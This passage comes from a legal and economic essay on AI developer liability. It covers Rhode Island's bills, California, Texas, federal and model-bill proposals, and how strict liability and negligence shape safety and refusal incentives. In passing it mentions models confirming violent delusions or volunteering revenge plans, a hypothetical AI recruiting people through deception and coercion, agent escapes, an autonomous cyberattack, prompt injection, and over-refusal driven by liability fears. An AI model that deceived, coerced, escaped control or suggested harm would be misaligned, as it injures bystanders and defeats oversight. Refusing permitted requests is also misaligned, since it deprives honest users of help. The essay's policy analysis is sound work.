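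H 8052 is meant to fill a gap in the law, but it could open another by weakening strict product liability claims in the same way. Suppose a self-driving car's software stops working for two seconds and the car hits a wall. A jury could normally find the car defective. Under the bill, the car's maker could argue that the crash was only a capabilities failure, because a human driver who has an unexpected seizure is not negligent.

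The defences in H 8052 still refer to "covered models", a term that the 2025 bill defined but the 2026 bill does not. This may be a drafting mistake. A judge would have to guess whether the defences protect every developer or none.

### The neighbour case under the Rhode Island bills

Both bills make the developer's liability depend on whether the user intended the model's conduct, not on whether he intended the injury. That distinction may decide the neighbour's claim, because the man means to hurt her in every version of the case.

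In version 1, the man asked whether he was imagining things and did not intend the model to confirm a delusion. The woman would still have to show that a human who did what the model did would have been at least negligent, which is plausible if the human kept confirming the delusion for weeks to a man who was obviously ill. The developer would argue that the man was careless to trust a chatbot about poison. That argument might succeed, because American courts generally hold mentally ill adults to the ordinary standard of care.

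In version 2, the woman's claim fails under both bills, because the man wanted the answer he got and a human adviser who believed his story about a novel would probably not have been negligent. H 8052 could even leave her worse off than she is now. If the developer had ignored other warnings about the man, she could ordinarily sue it for negligence, but under the bill the model's reasonable behaviour might give the developer an absolute defence.

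In version 3, a human who volunteered the plan might well have committed a tort or a crime, and the jury would presume that the model had the matching state of mind. The man adopted the plan only after the model offered it, so he did not intend the offer. Under H 5224, the developer would argue that anyone who talks to a sycophantic chatbot about revenge could anticipate a suggestion. Under H 8052, the developer would have to argue that such talk was careless, which is harder if the man was only venting.

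The sponsors seem to have had a simpler rule in mind. They said in their press release that developers would not be liable when a user's intentional or negligent behaviour caused the harm. Under that rule the woman loses in all three versions, because the man attacked her deliberately. The wording of the bills favours her in versions 1 and 3, but a judge who found it ambiguous might follow the sponsors. She would also have to show that the attack was not a superseding cause.

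### Does any carelessness by the user free the developer?

Under H 8052, a user's carelessness frees the developer from strict liability, as long as it led to the model's conduct. Suppose an AI system steers a delivery robot into a pedestrian, causing a loss of $500,000. The user had ignored a notice to install an update that would have prevented the accident, and a jury would assign him 10% of the responsibility. If damages were divided by share of responsibility, the developer would pay $450,000, but under H 8052's strict liability rule it would pay nothing.

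The pedestrian could still sue the user, who may have no money, or try to prove that the developer was careless. But she would lose the bill's main benefit because of a stranger's small mistake. Rhode Island abandoned this all-or-nothing approach for ordinary negligence cases decades ago. It now reduces an injured person's award by her own share of the fault, however large, so it would be odd to treat the pedestrian more harshly for someone else's fault than for her own.

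The plaintiff also seems to have to prove that the user was not careless, although it is the user and the developer who have the records of his conversations with the system. A better bill would make the developer prove that the user was at fault, and would let that fault reduce the award instead of cancelling it.

Under H 8052, a firm that fine-tunes a model is both a developer and an intermediary. Oddly, its own carelessness would therefore defeat the strict liability claim against it, and the victim would have to sue it for negligence instead.

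The developer would still be liable for some deliberate misuse. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker who hides the instructions has not modified the model and is arguably not its user. If a human assistant would have been negligent to obey those instructions, the developer would be strictly liable for what the agent did, even though a criminal planned it.

### Arguments for and against the Rhode Island bills

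Weil's main argument to the House Judiciary Committee is that existing negligence law is too narrow (Weil 2025, *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224*). When the driver of a heavy SUV hits a pedestrian, courts consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to ask similarly whether an AI developer skipped a well-established safety technique, but not whether it should have released the model at all. If the established techniques are inadequate, as many AI researchers believe, a developer could use all of them, injure someone and owe nothing.

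He thinks product liability adds little. It covers only commercial sellers and may not cover a model that the developer gives away or offers as a service, and courts usually judge a design by a test much like negligence. He also stressed that the bill would not increase developers' liability for misuse, because a user who intends harm or should have anticipated it is probably liable already. That is true, but a victim can recover little from a user who has no assets.

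The rule resembles vicarious liability in effect. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* criticises the Senate bill as a significant departure from the usual law of negligence. That description is accurate, because the jury applies a negligence standard to the model and disregards how careful the developer was.

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, opposed both House bills. In discussing the defences, it argued that general-purpose models perform so many functions that no human standard of care exists for them (TechNet 2026). Ramakrishnan raises the same problem for vicarious liability. In both contexts, the problem matters for bad advice but hardly for theft.

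TechNet also called the presumption about mental states an unworkable fiction, arguing that models produce outputs from statistical patterns and have no purposes. The bills do not depend on whether models have purposes, because the presumption only sorts conduct into existing legal categories, and the developer can rebut it. A stronger objection is that a jury may read human motives into a model's mistakes.

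The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) also argued that a model's original developer can rarely see how others use it, and that whoever controls a step should answer for that step. The bills partly follow this principle, since they release the developer when an intermediary is at fault. The principle is harder to apply to an accident in which everyone downstream behaved well. Even then, the developer at least chose the training, while an injured bystander controlled nothing. In its letter, the coalition also described H 8052 as covering only non-users, which was true of the 2025 bill but not of this one.

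TechNet's warning is stronger for freely downloadable models. Christopher Gilrein, its regional director, argued in 2025 that developers would have to account for any later misuse, and that nobody would publish a large model on those terms. Gilrein (2025) overstates this, because a person who strips out a model's safeguards to commit a crime is an intermediary whose intent frees the developer from liability. But a developer could still owe millions for an accident involving a copy that it gave away and could not monitor or recall. Gilrein was also right that the bill defines neither "user" nor "non-user". If a bank puts a chatbot on its website, the user might be the bank, its customer or both.

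PRA Group, a company that buys and collects overdue debts, objected to H 8052's wide definition of a developer. Wayland (2026), in *Memorandum in Opposition to Rhode Island HB 8052*, argued on its behalf that the bill would cover firms that are probably not its intended targets. An ordinary business that fine-tunes a small model for its own customer service would indeed become a developer.

H 8052 gives a victim no new claim when a criminal asks an AI for help and gets it. People can easily misunderstand this. In a letter supporting the bill, Rose (2026), a member of Rhode Islanders for Personal Privacy, argued that a new industry should not escape accountability and mentioned AI that facilitates crimes.

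None of the bills reached a vote in either chamber. On 11 February 2025, a House committee recommended holding H 5224 for further study (FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025)), and on 18 March a Senate committee recommended the same for S 358 (FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025)). H 8052 received the same recommendation on 26 March 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026). A new legislature sits in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bills.

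### What California and Texas have enacted

California made a much smaller change with the Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts. The bill bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a suit by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

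The statute bars one argument by the defendant but doesn't create a new claim, so the injured person still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of other people, so the statute doesn't bar OpenAI's misuse defence in *Raine*. In version 3 of the neighbour case, the developer could not argue that it owes nothing because the model produced the plan by itself. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen such a plan, which is nearly the same argument but one the statute allows.

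The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which has applied since 1 January 2026, makes liability depend on the developer's own purposes. The most relevant provision, in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Other provisions ban systems built with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse images or illegal deepfakes.

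These bans would rarely apply to a general-purpose chatbot. If a firm trains its model to please users and the model confirms delusions as a result, the firm is not aiming at violence, even if it knows about the problem. A company in xAI's position would probably fall outside the ban that requires a sole intent of producing illegal pictures, because its image generator has millions of ordinary uses.

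Only the state can enforce the act, though private plaintiffs can still bring ordinary tort claims. The attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation, and can then seek up to $200,000 for each violation that a court finds incurable. The act also protects a defendant from liability under it if "another person" uses its system in a prohibited way. Read literally, this would excuse a developer that built a tool for inciting crime if a customer then used it for that purpose. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result.

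### Proposals that keep the developer liable for misuse

Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, a user's bad intent would make the user a defendant too, without releasing the developer. The bill would make a developer strictly liable for a product that is unreasonably dangerous when someone uses or misuses it "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". An injured person could also sue over careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. A claim of defective design would normally require proof that a reasonable alternative was available.

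The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer cannot argue that a malfunction was never part of the design. Its definition of harm includes financial loss and emotional distress, which negligence law often does not cover.

A "deployer" who intentionally misuses a system and thereby causes harm is liable as if he were its developer. The term includes anyone who uses a system for personal purposes, such as the man in the neighbour case. In version 2, the bill would let the woman sue him, and also the developer if a safer design would have stopped such a familiar trick. The bill is less clear about how the two would share the loss. It makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that their own conduct caused, which combines two rules that normally exclude each other.

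The AI LEAD Act was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee at the last recorded action (WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* (2025)), and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. A similar bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), would treat a deployer as a developer if the deployer intentionally misused a product contrary to its express warranty.

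The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026. The user's intent plays little part in it. The most capable models would count as products and their developers as manufacturers. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* lists factors that help a court find a defect, including whether the model's safeguards were reasonably robust against foreseeable jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules). As in California, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously.

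A developer would escape liability only by proving that somebody else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count, nor would any change that the developer should have known its release would make possible. A firm that publishes a downloadable model knows that people will try to strip out its safeguards, so it could seldom use this exception. In Rhode Island, an intermediary's deliberate removal of the safeguards would defeat the strict liability claim, while under the model bill it might be evidence that the safeguards were too weak.

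### Illinois's proposed shield

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have made a developer liable for a "critical harm," the most serious kind, only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Under the bill, which OpenAI backed, the developer would also have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before releasing the model.

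A critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that "acts with no meaningful human intervention" and does something that would be a crime if a human did it. The shield would therefore cover both a terrorist's misuse and a model's malfunction. It would not have affected the suits over the Florida State University shooting, because the shooting had far fewer victims.

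Rhode Island's bills use a very similar comparison with human conduct to make the developer liable, whereas Illinois's would use it to identify injuries for which a merely careless developer is not liable. The Illinois protection would cover a firm that failed to notice an obvious danger, but probably not one that noticed the danger and carried on.

Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444's standard was weak and the bill was unlikely to pass. A rival bill, SB 3261, would make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. SB 3444 missed its deadline in May 2026 and went back to the Senate's assignments committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

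### Crimes without a human in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Two enacted statutes also compare a model's conduct with human crime, but they use the comparison to decide what developers must plan for and report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Qualifying incidents include those in which a model, acting without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The break-in at Hugging Face was an autonomous cyberattack, but almost certainly far too small to meet either threshold.

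New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered any autonomous conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Later amendments made the act similar to California's law.

Large developers must publish their plans for managing these risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The states can fine developers that do not comply. Neither statute gives an injured person a claim for compensation, although her lawyers could cite a developer's published plan as evidence of which precautions the developer thought feasible.

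### Could Congress override state liability law?

Congress could override state AI laws, but it does not seem to have done so by early December 2026. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules, and the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower draft that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

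That phrase might well cover a statute like H 8052, which singles out people who train models. Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone, so suits like *Raine* would have a good chance of surviving. AB 316 is harder to classify because it concerns only AI but applies to users as well as developers.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September 2026. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). No text was public then. The wording would determine whether victims could sue for a breach of the federal duty and whether "state AI laws" included state tort law. If the bill removed state claims without creating a federal one,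 an injured person could have less legal recourse than she has now.

The AI LEAD Act would displace only state laws that conflict with it, and states could still give stronger protection. A House Democrat has also released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

### Whose intent matters under each text

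| Text | Status, December 2026 | Whose intent matters | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island H 5224 and H 8052 | Held in committee | The user's and any intermediary's, plus a presumed intent for the model where the tort requires one | The developer is strictly liable only if the people downstream neither intended the model's conduct nor should have anticipated it (2025) or carelessly caused it (2026) |
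| California AB 316 | In force | Nobody's | No defendant can blame the system's autonomy |
| Texas TRAIGA | In force | The developer's or deployer's | The state can seek penalties, but victims get no new claim |
| AI LEAD Act | In a Senate committee | The deployer's, which includes an ordinary user's | Intentional misuse makes that person liable, and the developer still answers for defects and foreseeable misuse |
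| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Proposal | Nobody's, though the developer's foresight matters | The developer answers for defects unless an unforeseeable alteration caused the harm |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Stalled | The developer's | A developer that meets the publication rules pays for a catastrophe only if it acted intentionally or recklessly |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | In force; in force from January 2027 | A human's, imagined in the model's place | Developers must plan for such events and report serious incidents |

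## What does each rule give developers a reason to do?

Strict liability gives a developer a reason to prevent every injury it can prevent for less than it would pay in damages. It also gives the developer a reason to refuse useful requests, because users bear most of the harm from a refusal. A negligence rule can avoid that problem if courts count what users lose from refusals, but it gives developers less reason to look for new precautions. Under either rule, a developer may prefer not to investigate a danger, and neither rule works well when the possible loss exceeds everything the firm owns. These predictions come mostly from economic models, and there is much less evidence about what real companies do.

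### How liability affects care

In the standard economic account, an injury to a bystander is a cost that a firm imposes on someone else, and liability makes the firm pay it. Under strict liability, a rational firm takes every precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids, and pays for the injuries that remain. Under negligence, the firm pays only if it left out a precaution that a reasonable firm would have taken, so it takes the precautions a court would require, and victims bear the remaining losses. If courts set the standard correctly, both rules lead to the same precautions.

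Negligence and strict liability differ in how much risky activity they lead people to do. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the shop because it is slightly prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, but hardly any court would call the choice negligent. Under strict liability, he would take the long route only if the view was worth more to him than the added danger. Strict liability would similarly give a developer a reason to release fewer models, or to release them later, even if it tested each one carefully.

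Strict liability also rewards research. Suppose a $1 million project has a 30% chance of finding a free way to prevent $5 million of injuries. The project would prevent $1.5 million of injuries on average, so a strictly liable developer would fund it. Under negligence the developer could skip it, because a court would rarely blame a firm for not using a method that nobody had invented. However, Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that safety research is a public good. If rivals can copy the method, much of the benefit goes to them, and even a strictly liable developer will do too little research.

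Liability matters most for injuries to third parties. Weil points out that a dissatisfied user can switch to a competitor, but a bystander is not a customer and cannot pressure the developer by leaving.

### Safeguard A and refusal policy B

Two hypothetical precautions show where the rules lead to different results. Safeguard A is software that stops a chatbot from confirming violent delusions or volunteering plans for revenge, as in versions 1 and 3 of the neighbour case. It costs the developer $2 million a year, cuts expected harm by $5 million, and takes nothing of value from users.

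Refusal policy B stops the chatbot from describing realistic violence for anyone, including the man in version 2 who pretended to be a novelist. It costs the developer $1 million in lost subscriptions and honest users $6 million in lost help, but prevents a different $5 million of expected harm. On net, society gains $3 million from the safeguard and loses $2 million from the refusal policy.

If the developer has no other reason to build safeguard A, it does so only if it would otherwise bear more than 40% of the $5 million loss. It may well bear less. For example, if half the victims never sue and juries assign the developer 60% of the responsibility under several liability, it bears 30%, or $1.5 million, and saves money by leaving the safeguard out. The threshold is the same under negligence, even though leaving the safeguard out is careless, because damages cover only the injuries the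 safeguard would have prevented.

Policy B costs the developer only $1 million, so a developer that bears more than 20% of the loss adopts it. Under full strict liability, the developer spends $1 million to save $5 million and does not bear the $6 million that users lose. A correctly applied negligence rule counts the users' loss as part of the policy's burden, which brings the total to $7 million. This is more than the harm the policy prevents, so the developer can reasonably do without it and owes nothing.

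| Rule | Builds safeguard A? | Adopts policy B? | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | No | $0 |
| Strict liability, developer bears 30% | No | Yes | –$2 million |
| Strict liability, developer bears everything | Yes | Yes | $1 million |
| Negligence, court counts users' losses | Yes | No | $3 million |
| Negligence, court ignores users' losses | Yes | Yes | $1 million |

The negligence rows assume that a careless developer bears the whole loss. With these numbers, weak strict liability is worse than none, because a developer that bears 30% of the loss cuts back on helpful answers but still does not pay for the useful safeguard. The negligence result depends heavily on the court. A jury sees the injured woman but not the novelists, so it may treat policy B as a $1 million precaution that the developer skipped to save money.

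The example also assumes that the developer cannot charge users for most of the help it gives them. Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, argues that liability is not a ban. A railway that must pay for crops burned by its sparks will keep running if the trains are worth more than the crops, and passengers will pay slightly higher fares. Similarly, users could pay to keep the chatbot helpful, but the developer would need more than $4 million of extra revenue before it dropped policy B. A reader of Wentworth's post objects that makers usually capture only a small part of their products' value. That seems especially true of chatbots, which many people use for free.

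### When the user could also have prevented the harm

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier 2005) models a dangerous product, such as a gun, whose maker and user can each reduce the risk to strangers. If users can pay for all the harm they cause, the best rule holds only them liable. They then take proper care, pay extra for safer products, and buy the product only if it is worth its full cost, including the injuries.

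Under the best strict liability rule in the basic model, a user who cannot pay the full damages pays what he can, and the maker pays the rest. The user still takes too little care, because he can lose only what he owns, but the maker has a full incentive to improve the design. Joint and several liability has roughly this effect when a man with no money attacks his neighbour.

Hay and Spier assume that buyers can see how safe a product is, but chatbot users rarely can. They also show that requiring the maker to cover the shortfall can backfire when users differ. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot, and one dangerous user will cause $2,000 of expected harm a year. If the developer cannot make the chatbot safer or identify him, it must charge everyone $20 more a year. Fifty harmless users who value the service at $15 a year leave, so the extra charge for those who remain rises to $40. The dangerous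 user stays because he values the service at more than $40. The users who left have together lost $750 of benefit a year, and the rule has prevented no injuries.

Unlike the gun makers in this model, a chatbot developer can monitor conversations and close a dangerous user's account without changing the price for everyone else. The warning is therefore more relevant to firms that publish downloadable AI models.

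### Are user errors really design problems?

Wentworth argues that many apparent user errors come from bad design. His example is an aircraft, he thinks the B-52, whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear while landing because its lever was identical to the flap lever beside it. Engineers fixed this by putting a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. Wentworth extends the argument to deliberate misuse. Some people will always misuse a popular product, so he thinks only the maker can realistically reduce the total amount of misuse.

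One reader replies that Wentworth overlooks the difference between carelessness and malice. A single design change can spare millions of users from having to pay constant attention. But a malicious user can prevent the harm simply by not committing it, and he will adapt to whatever safeguard the maker adds. Another reader points out that the victim may be able to prevent the harm most easily, since keeping an heirloom in a vault is easier than making a backpack that cannot carry stolen goods.

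The difference between carelessness and malice is a good reason to make the attacker pay first, but the developer may still have worthwhile precautions to take. A man who plans to injure his neighbour already faces prison, so releasing the developer from liability would hardly make the man feel more responsible, but it would remove the developer's reason to build safeguard A. Wentworth's revised proposal would make the maker pay for deliberate harm and then recover what it can from the wrongdoer, which is close to Hay and Spier's rule.

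The aircraft story best fits version 1 of the neighbour case, because a frightened man who trusts a fluent, confident reply is making a mistake that the product makes more likely.

### Subsidies and over-refusal

In a Lawfare article, Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung gave tort law a useful but secondary role in governing AI, behind regulation. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers do not bear the risks they create. He expects strict liability to discourage innovation only where the risks exceed the benefits. If AI benefits people who do not pay for it, he would reward developers with grants, tax credits and prizes, but still make them pay for injuries.

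Ramakrishnan answers that such subsidies would not prevent over-refusal. A $10 million research grant would not change the decision about policy B, because the developer would keep the grant either way and still save $4 million by refusing. The government would have to pay the developer more than $4 million specifically to answer those requests. Officials would have to set a separate payment for every kind of answer that is useful but sometimes dangerous. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will create such a scheme, or that an agency could run it well.

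His examples suggest that developers often face these decisions. A developer must decide, for instance, how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of an ordinary medicine. If it must pay whenever someone uses the model's answer to harm themselves, it will make the model refuse too often. Strict liability could also lead a developer to sell to businesses rather than the public, even if the public would benefit more, because members of the public are more likely than corporate customers to use a chatbot during a mental health crisis.

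This objection to strict liability is convincing where precautions resemble policy B, but weak where they resemble safeguard A. Weil similarly argues that liability will mostly push developers to reduce risks if they can do so without losing many benefits. The disagreement therefore depends partly on which kind of precaution is more common. Precautions against malfunctions, such as a model encouraging suicide, often take little of value from users, while precautions against misuse of accurate information are more likely to deprive honest users of something useful.

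Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether releasing a model can be negligent when nobody knows how to prevent its dangerous behaviour. Weil doubts that it can, but Ramakrishnan replies that the decision to release it can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

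That precedent would help against a model that nobody should have released, but much less against a useful model that the developer should have held back for another six months. Weil's objection therefore still applies to many ordinary release decisions. Still, Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended itself by calling its model's behaviour impossible to prevent. In *Raine*, for example, OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health.

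### Strict liability for dangerous capabilities

A narrower proposal would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Sending email efficiently would not qualify, even though criminals use that ability. The proposal would limit over-refusal because most useful answers would remain under negligence law.

American courts would have to extend their existing rules to hold AI developers strictly liable. They have generally applied strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to people who use explosives or other dangerous things, not to those who sell them. Under the third *Restatement*, an activity in common use cannot qualify as abnormally dangerous. Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models is not in common use because it takes so much computing power. He thinks the dispute is over whether doing so creates a foreseeable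 and highly significant risk even when the developer takes reasonable care. Ramakrishnan expects the common-use argument to weaken as more developers build such models.

Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could draw a clear line between capabilities. If a model that can attack a power grid by itself counts as abnormally dangerous, a court would have to decide whether that label also covers a model that only finds flaws in sophisticated software, or one that finds them in simple software. He thinks these models differ only in the size of the risk, which negligence law already considers. Negligence law can also consider that defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws.

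The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, bases liability mainly on the size of the harm. A developer would be strictly liable, whatever its users intended, if its models caused at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Illinois's stalled bill used similar thresholds to protect developers from liability, so the two proposals would give developers almost opposite incentives to prevent a catastrophe.

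Counting the harm is easier than classifying capabilities, but it makes liability jump at a threshold. The bill adds up deaths over any 12 months, whether they come from one event or many. A developer whose chatbots contributed to 99 deaths in that period would owe nothing under the bill, and the next death could make it strictly liable for all 100. A developer near the threshold therefore has a strong reason both to prevent the next death and to dispute its part in the earlier ones.

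### Reasons not to look

Rules that depend on knowledge or intent can reward a developer for not finding out about problems with its model. Suppose a developer suspects its model produces violent plans unprompted. If it runs a test and confirms the problem, it must either pay for a repair or risk punitive damages for carrying on. If it never runs the test, it saves money and can truthfully deny that it knew. Courts can sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a firm with only a vague suspicion may escape that rule. Firms also have a reason to keep their aims out of writing, because the makers of Alien Chat went to prison partly for what they had written in their system prompt.

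Negligence reduces this problem, because a firm is also responsible for what it should have known. However, Ramakrishnan argues that any tort liability can discourage developers from studying and disclosing dangers. A record of careful testing may show that the firm was diligent, but it may also help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the injury and that managers knew of the risk.

A comment on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* (2026) suggests that no-fault liability would remove the danger of producing such evidence. A developer that has to pay regardless of what it knew has less reason to remain ignorant. Ramakrishnan thinks this would solve only part of the problem at best. Evidence that a firm knew of a danger would still increase punitive damages, and strict liability would make evidence of causation even more costly to the firm.

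Which of them is right probably depends on who holds that evidence. If a saved chat log already shows what the model wrote, a strictly liable developer gains little by avoiding tests and can save money by finding the flaw early. If the developer's own records are the only evidence that could connect the model to an injury, the developer has a reason not to keep them.

Ramakrishnan describes a developer deciding whether to publish a model for anyone to download. If hackers use a downloaded copy, their victims may be unable to prove which model was involved, whereas a model that runs on the developer's computers leaves records. A developer that wants to avoid lawsuits may therefore choose the more dangerous form of release. Negligence gives the developer a reason not to do this, because the choice could itself be careless, but strict liability does not.

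A negligence rule can also reward precautions that mainly look good in court. Wentworth complains that doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from malpractice claims while hospitals neglect handwashing. Ramakrishnan, however, sees an advantage in a rule that lets lawyers tell a company's managers that following best practice will help protect the firm. Both effects are plausible, and the result depends on whether the practices that impress a court also prevent injuries.

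A broad misuse defence, under which breaking the terms of use is enough to defeat a claim, would give developers an even cheaper way to avoid liability. A developer could spend a few thousand dollars on a list of prohibitions instead of $2 million on safeguard A. It would gain most from prohibitions that ordinary people constantly break, such as a ban on relying on the chatbot's answers. One of Wentworth's readers predicts that sellers would shift all liability to their customers through standard contracts, which hardly anyone refuses to sign. Current law limits this strategy because a prohibited use may still be foreseeable and the contract does not bind third parties. The Future of Life Institute bill would go further and override contrary terms of use in claims over catastrophes.

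### Losses larger than the firm

A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of liability stops growing once the damages would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model, without precautions, has a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The cost of each programme plus the expected loss is very different for the firm than for society.

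| Programme | Cost | Remaining chance | Firm's total under strict liability | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would choose the comprehensive programme, but a strictly liable firm that considers only its own money would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the firm a better incentive, because it can escape liability by being careful. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable, the firm pays only the programme's $50 million cost, which is less than $60 million.

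But negligence also has limits in his example. If the court required the comprehensive programme, the firm would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it would go back to the basic programme. A stricter standard would therefore reduce safety. Damages alone would not change the firm's choice, though its reputation and its managers' consciences might.

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that uses deception and coercion to recruit 100 people for a drug trial, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive a further $20 million in punitive damages, so the developer would pay for the larger risk while it still had the money.

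Those awards would be 200 times the compensation, far more than the Supreme Court has normally allowed. Weil also acknowledges that a plaintiff must usually prove malice or recklessness to win them. The jury would need a good estimate of a very small probability. If it put the risk at 2% instead of 0.2%, the developer would owe $20 billion. And the method fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, a limit Weil acknowledges.

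Wentworth supports strict liability but opposes punitive damages, because he thinks they effectively ban an activity instead of putting a price on it. This is a good objection to awards meant to force a company to change its behaviour, but a weaker one to Weil's version of punitive damages, which tries to match the payment to the risk. Under that version, a developer could still deploy the system if the expected benefits were large enough.

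Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance in amounts that increase with their models' dangerous capabilities. An insurer that stands to lose money has a reason to demand tests before it sells a policy, and a developer that could neither buy insurance nor raise enough capital itself could not deploy the model. The requirement would work best where insurers can estimate the risk. Ramakrishnan warns that the risk is difficult to estimate for general-purpose models because people can misuse them in so many ways. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, suggest that the availability of insurance should help determine how much liability is reasonable.

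If insurers excluded AI injuries from their policies, a rich developer would have more of its own money at stake and might take more care. A small developer might operate without cover and go bankrupt after a serious accident. If insurance were compulsory, the exclusion would keep the small developer out of the market.

### Evidence from companies

Some AI companies have changed their products around the time of a lawsuit, but the timing does not prove that the threat of damages was the reason. OpenAI announced parental controls after Adam Raine's parents sued, while it was also facing heavy press coverage. xAI restricted Grok's image generation a week before Ashley St. Clair sued. It may have expected lawsuits, but it was also facing public anger over Grok's images.

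Developers show some sign of worrying about over-refusal. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which contrasts frank help with cautious advice "driven by fear of liability". This shows that Anthropic recognised the problem, but not how often liability makes a model refuse.

The evidence on whether liability discourages disclosure is mixed. If California is right that OpenAI disclosed only some of its agents' escapes, that fits the theory, though a firm may also hide bad news to protect its sales. But OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack contained admissions that a plaintiff's lawyer could use against the company.

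For evidence from other industries, Wentworth cites Jason Crawford's history of workers' compensation in the United States. After employers became liable for fixed payments to injured workers regardless of fault, they added safety devices and enforced safety rules. Accident rates fell a great deal, but better machinery and other changes may explain part of the fall. Workers' compensation had an exception for wilful misconduct, so it is better evidence about accidents and malfunctions than about deliberate misuse.

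In the case of vaccines, however, Ramakrishnan thinks liability probably drove some useful products from the market. He cites Nora Freeman Engstrom's 2015 finding that after legislation shielded manufacturers from liability, research flourished and several new vaccines won approval. Large AI developers seem less likely to abandon their whole business, but the comparison supports the worry that they would withdraw particular features that mostly benefit other people.

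Lawsuits can also matter because of what they reveal. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that private lawyers' investigations had helped start some car recalls. He also quotes Brian Fitzpatrick's summary of several empirical studies, which found that reputational damage deterred companies more than the money they lost in court. One of the studies Fitzpatrick cites concerned criminal fraud, and customers may punish a firm that cheats them more readily than one that injures strangers. But if chatbot users care about such injuries, a developer that expects to bear only 30% of the loss might still build safeguard A to avoid a public trial over leaving it out.
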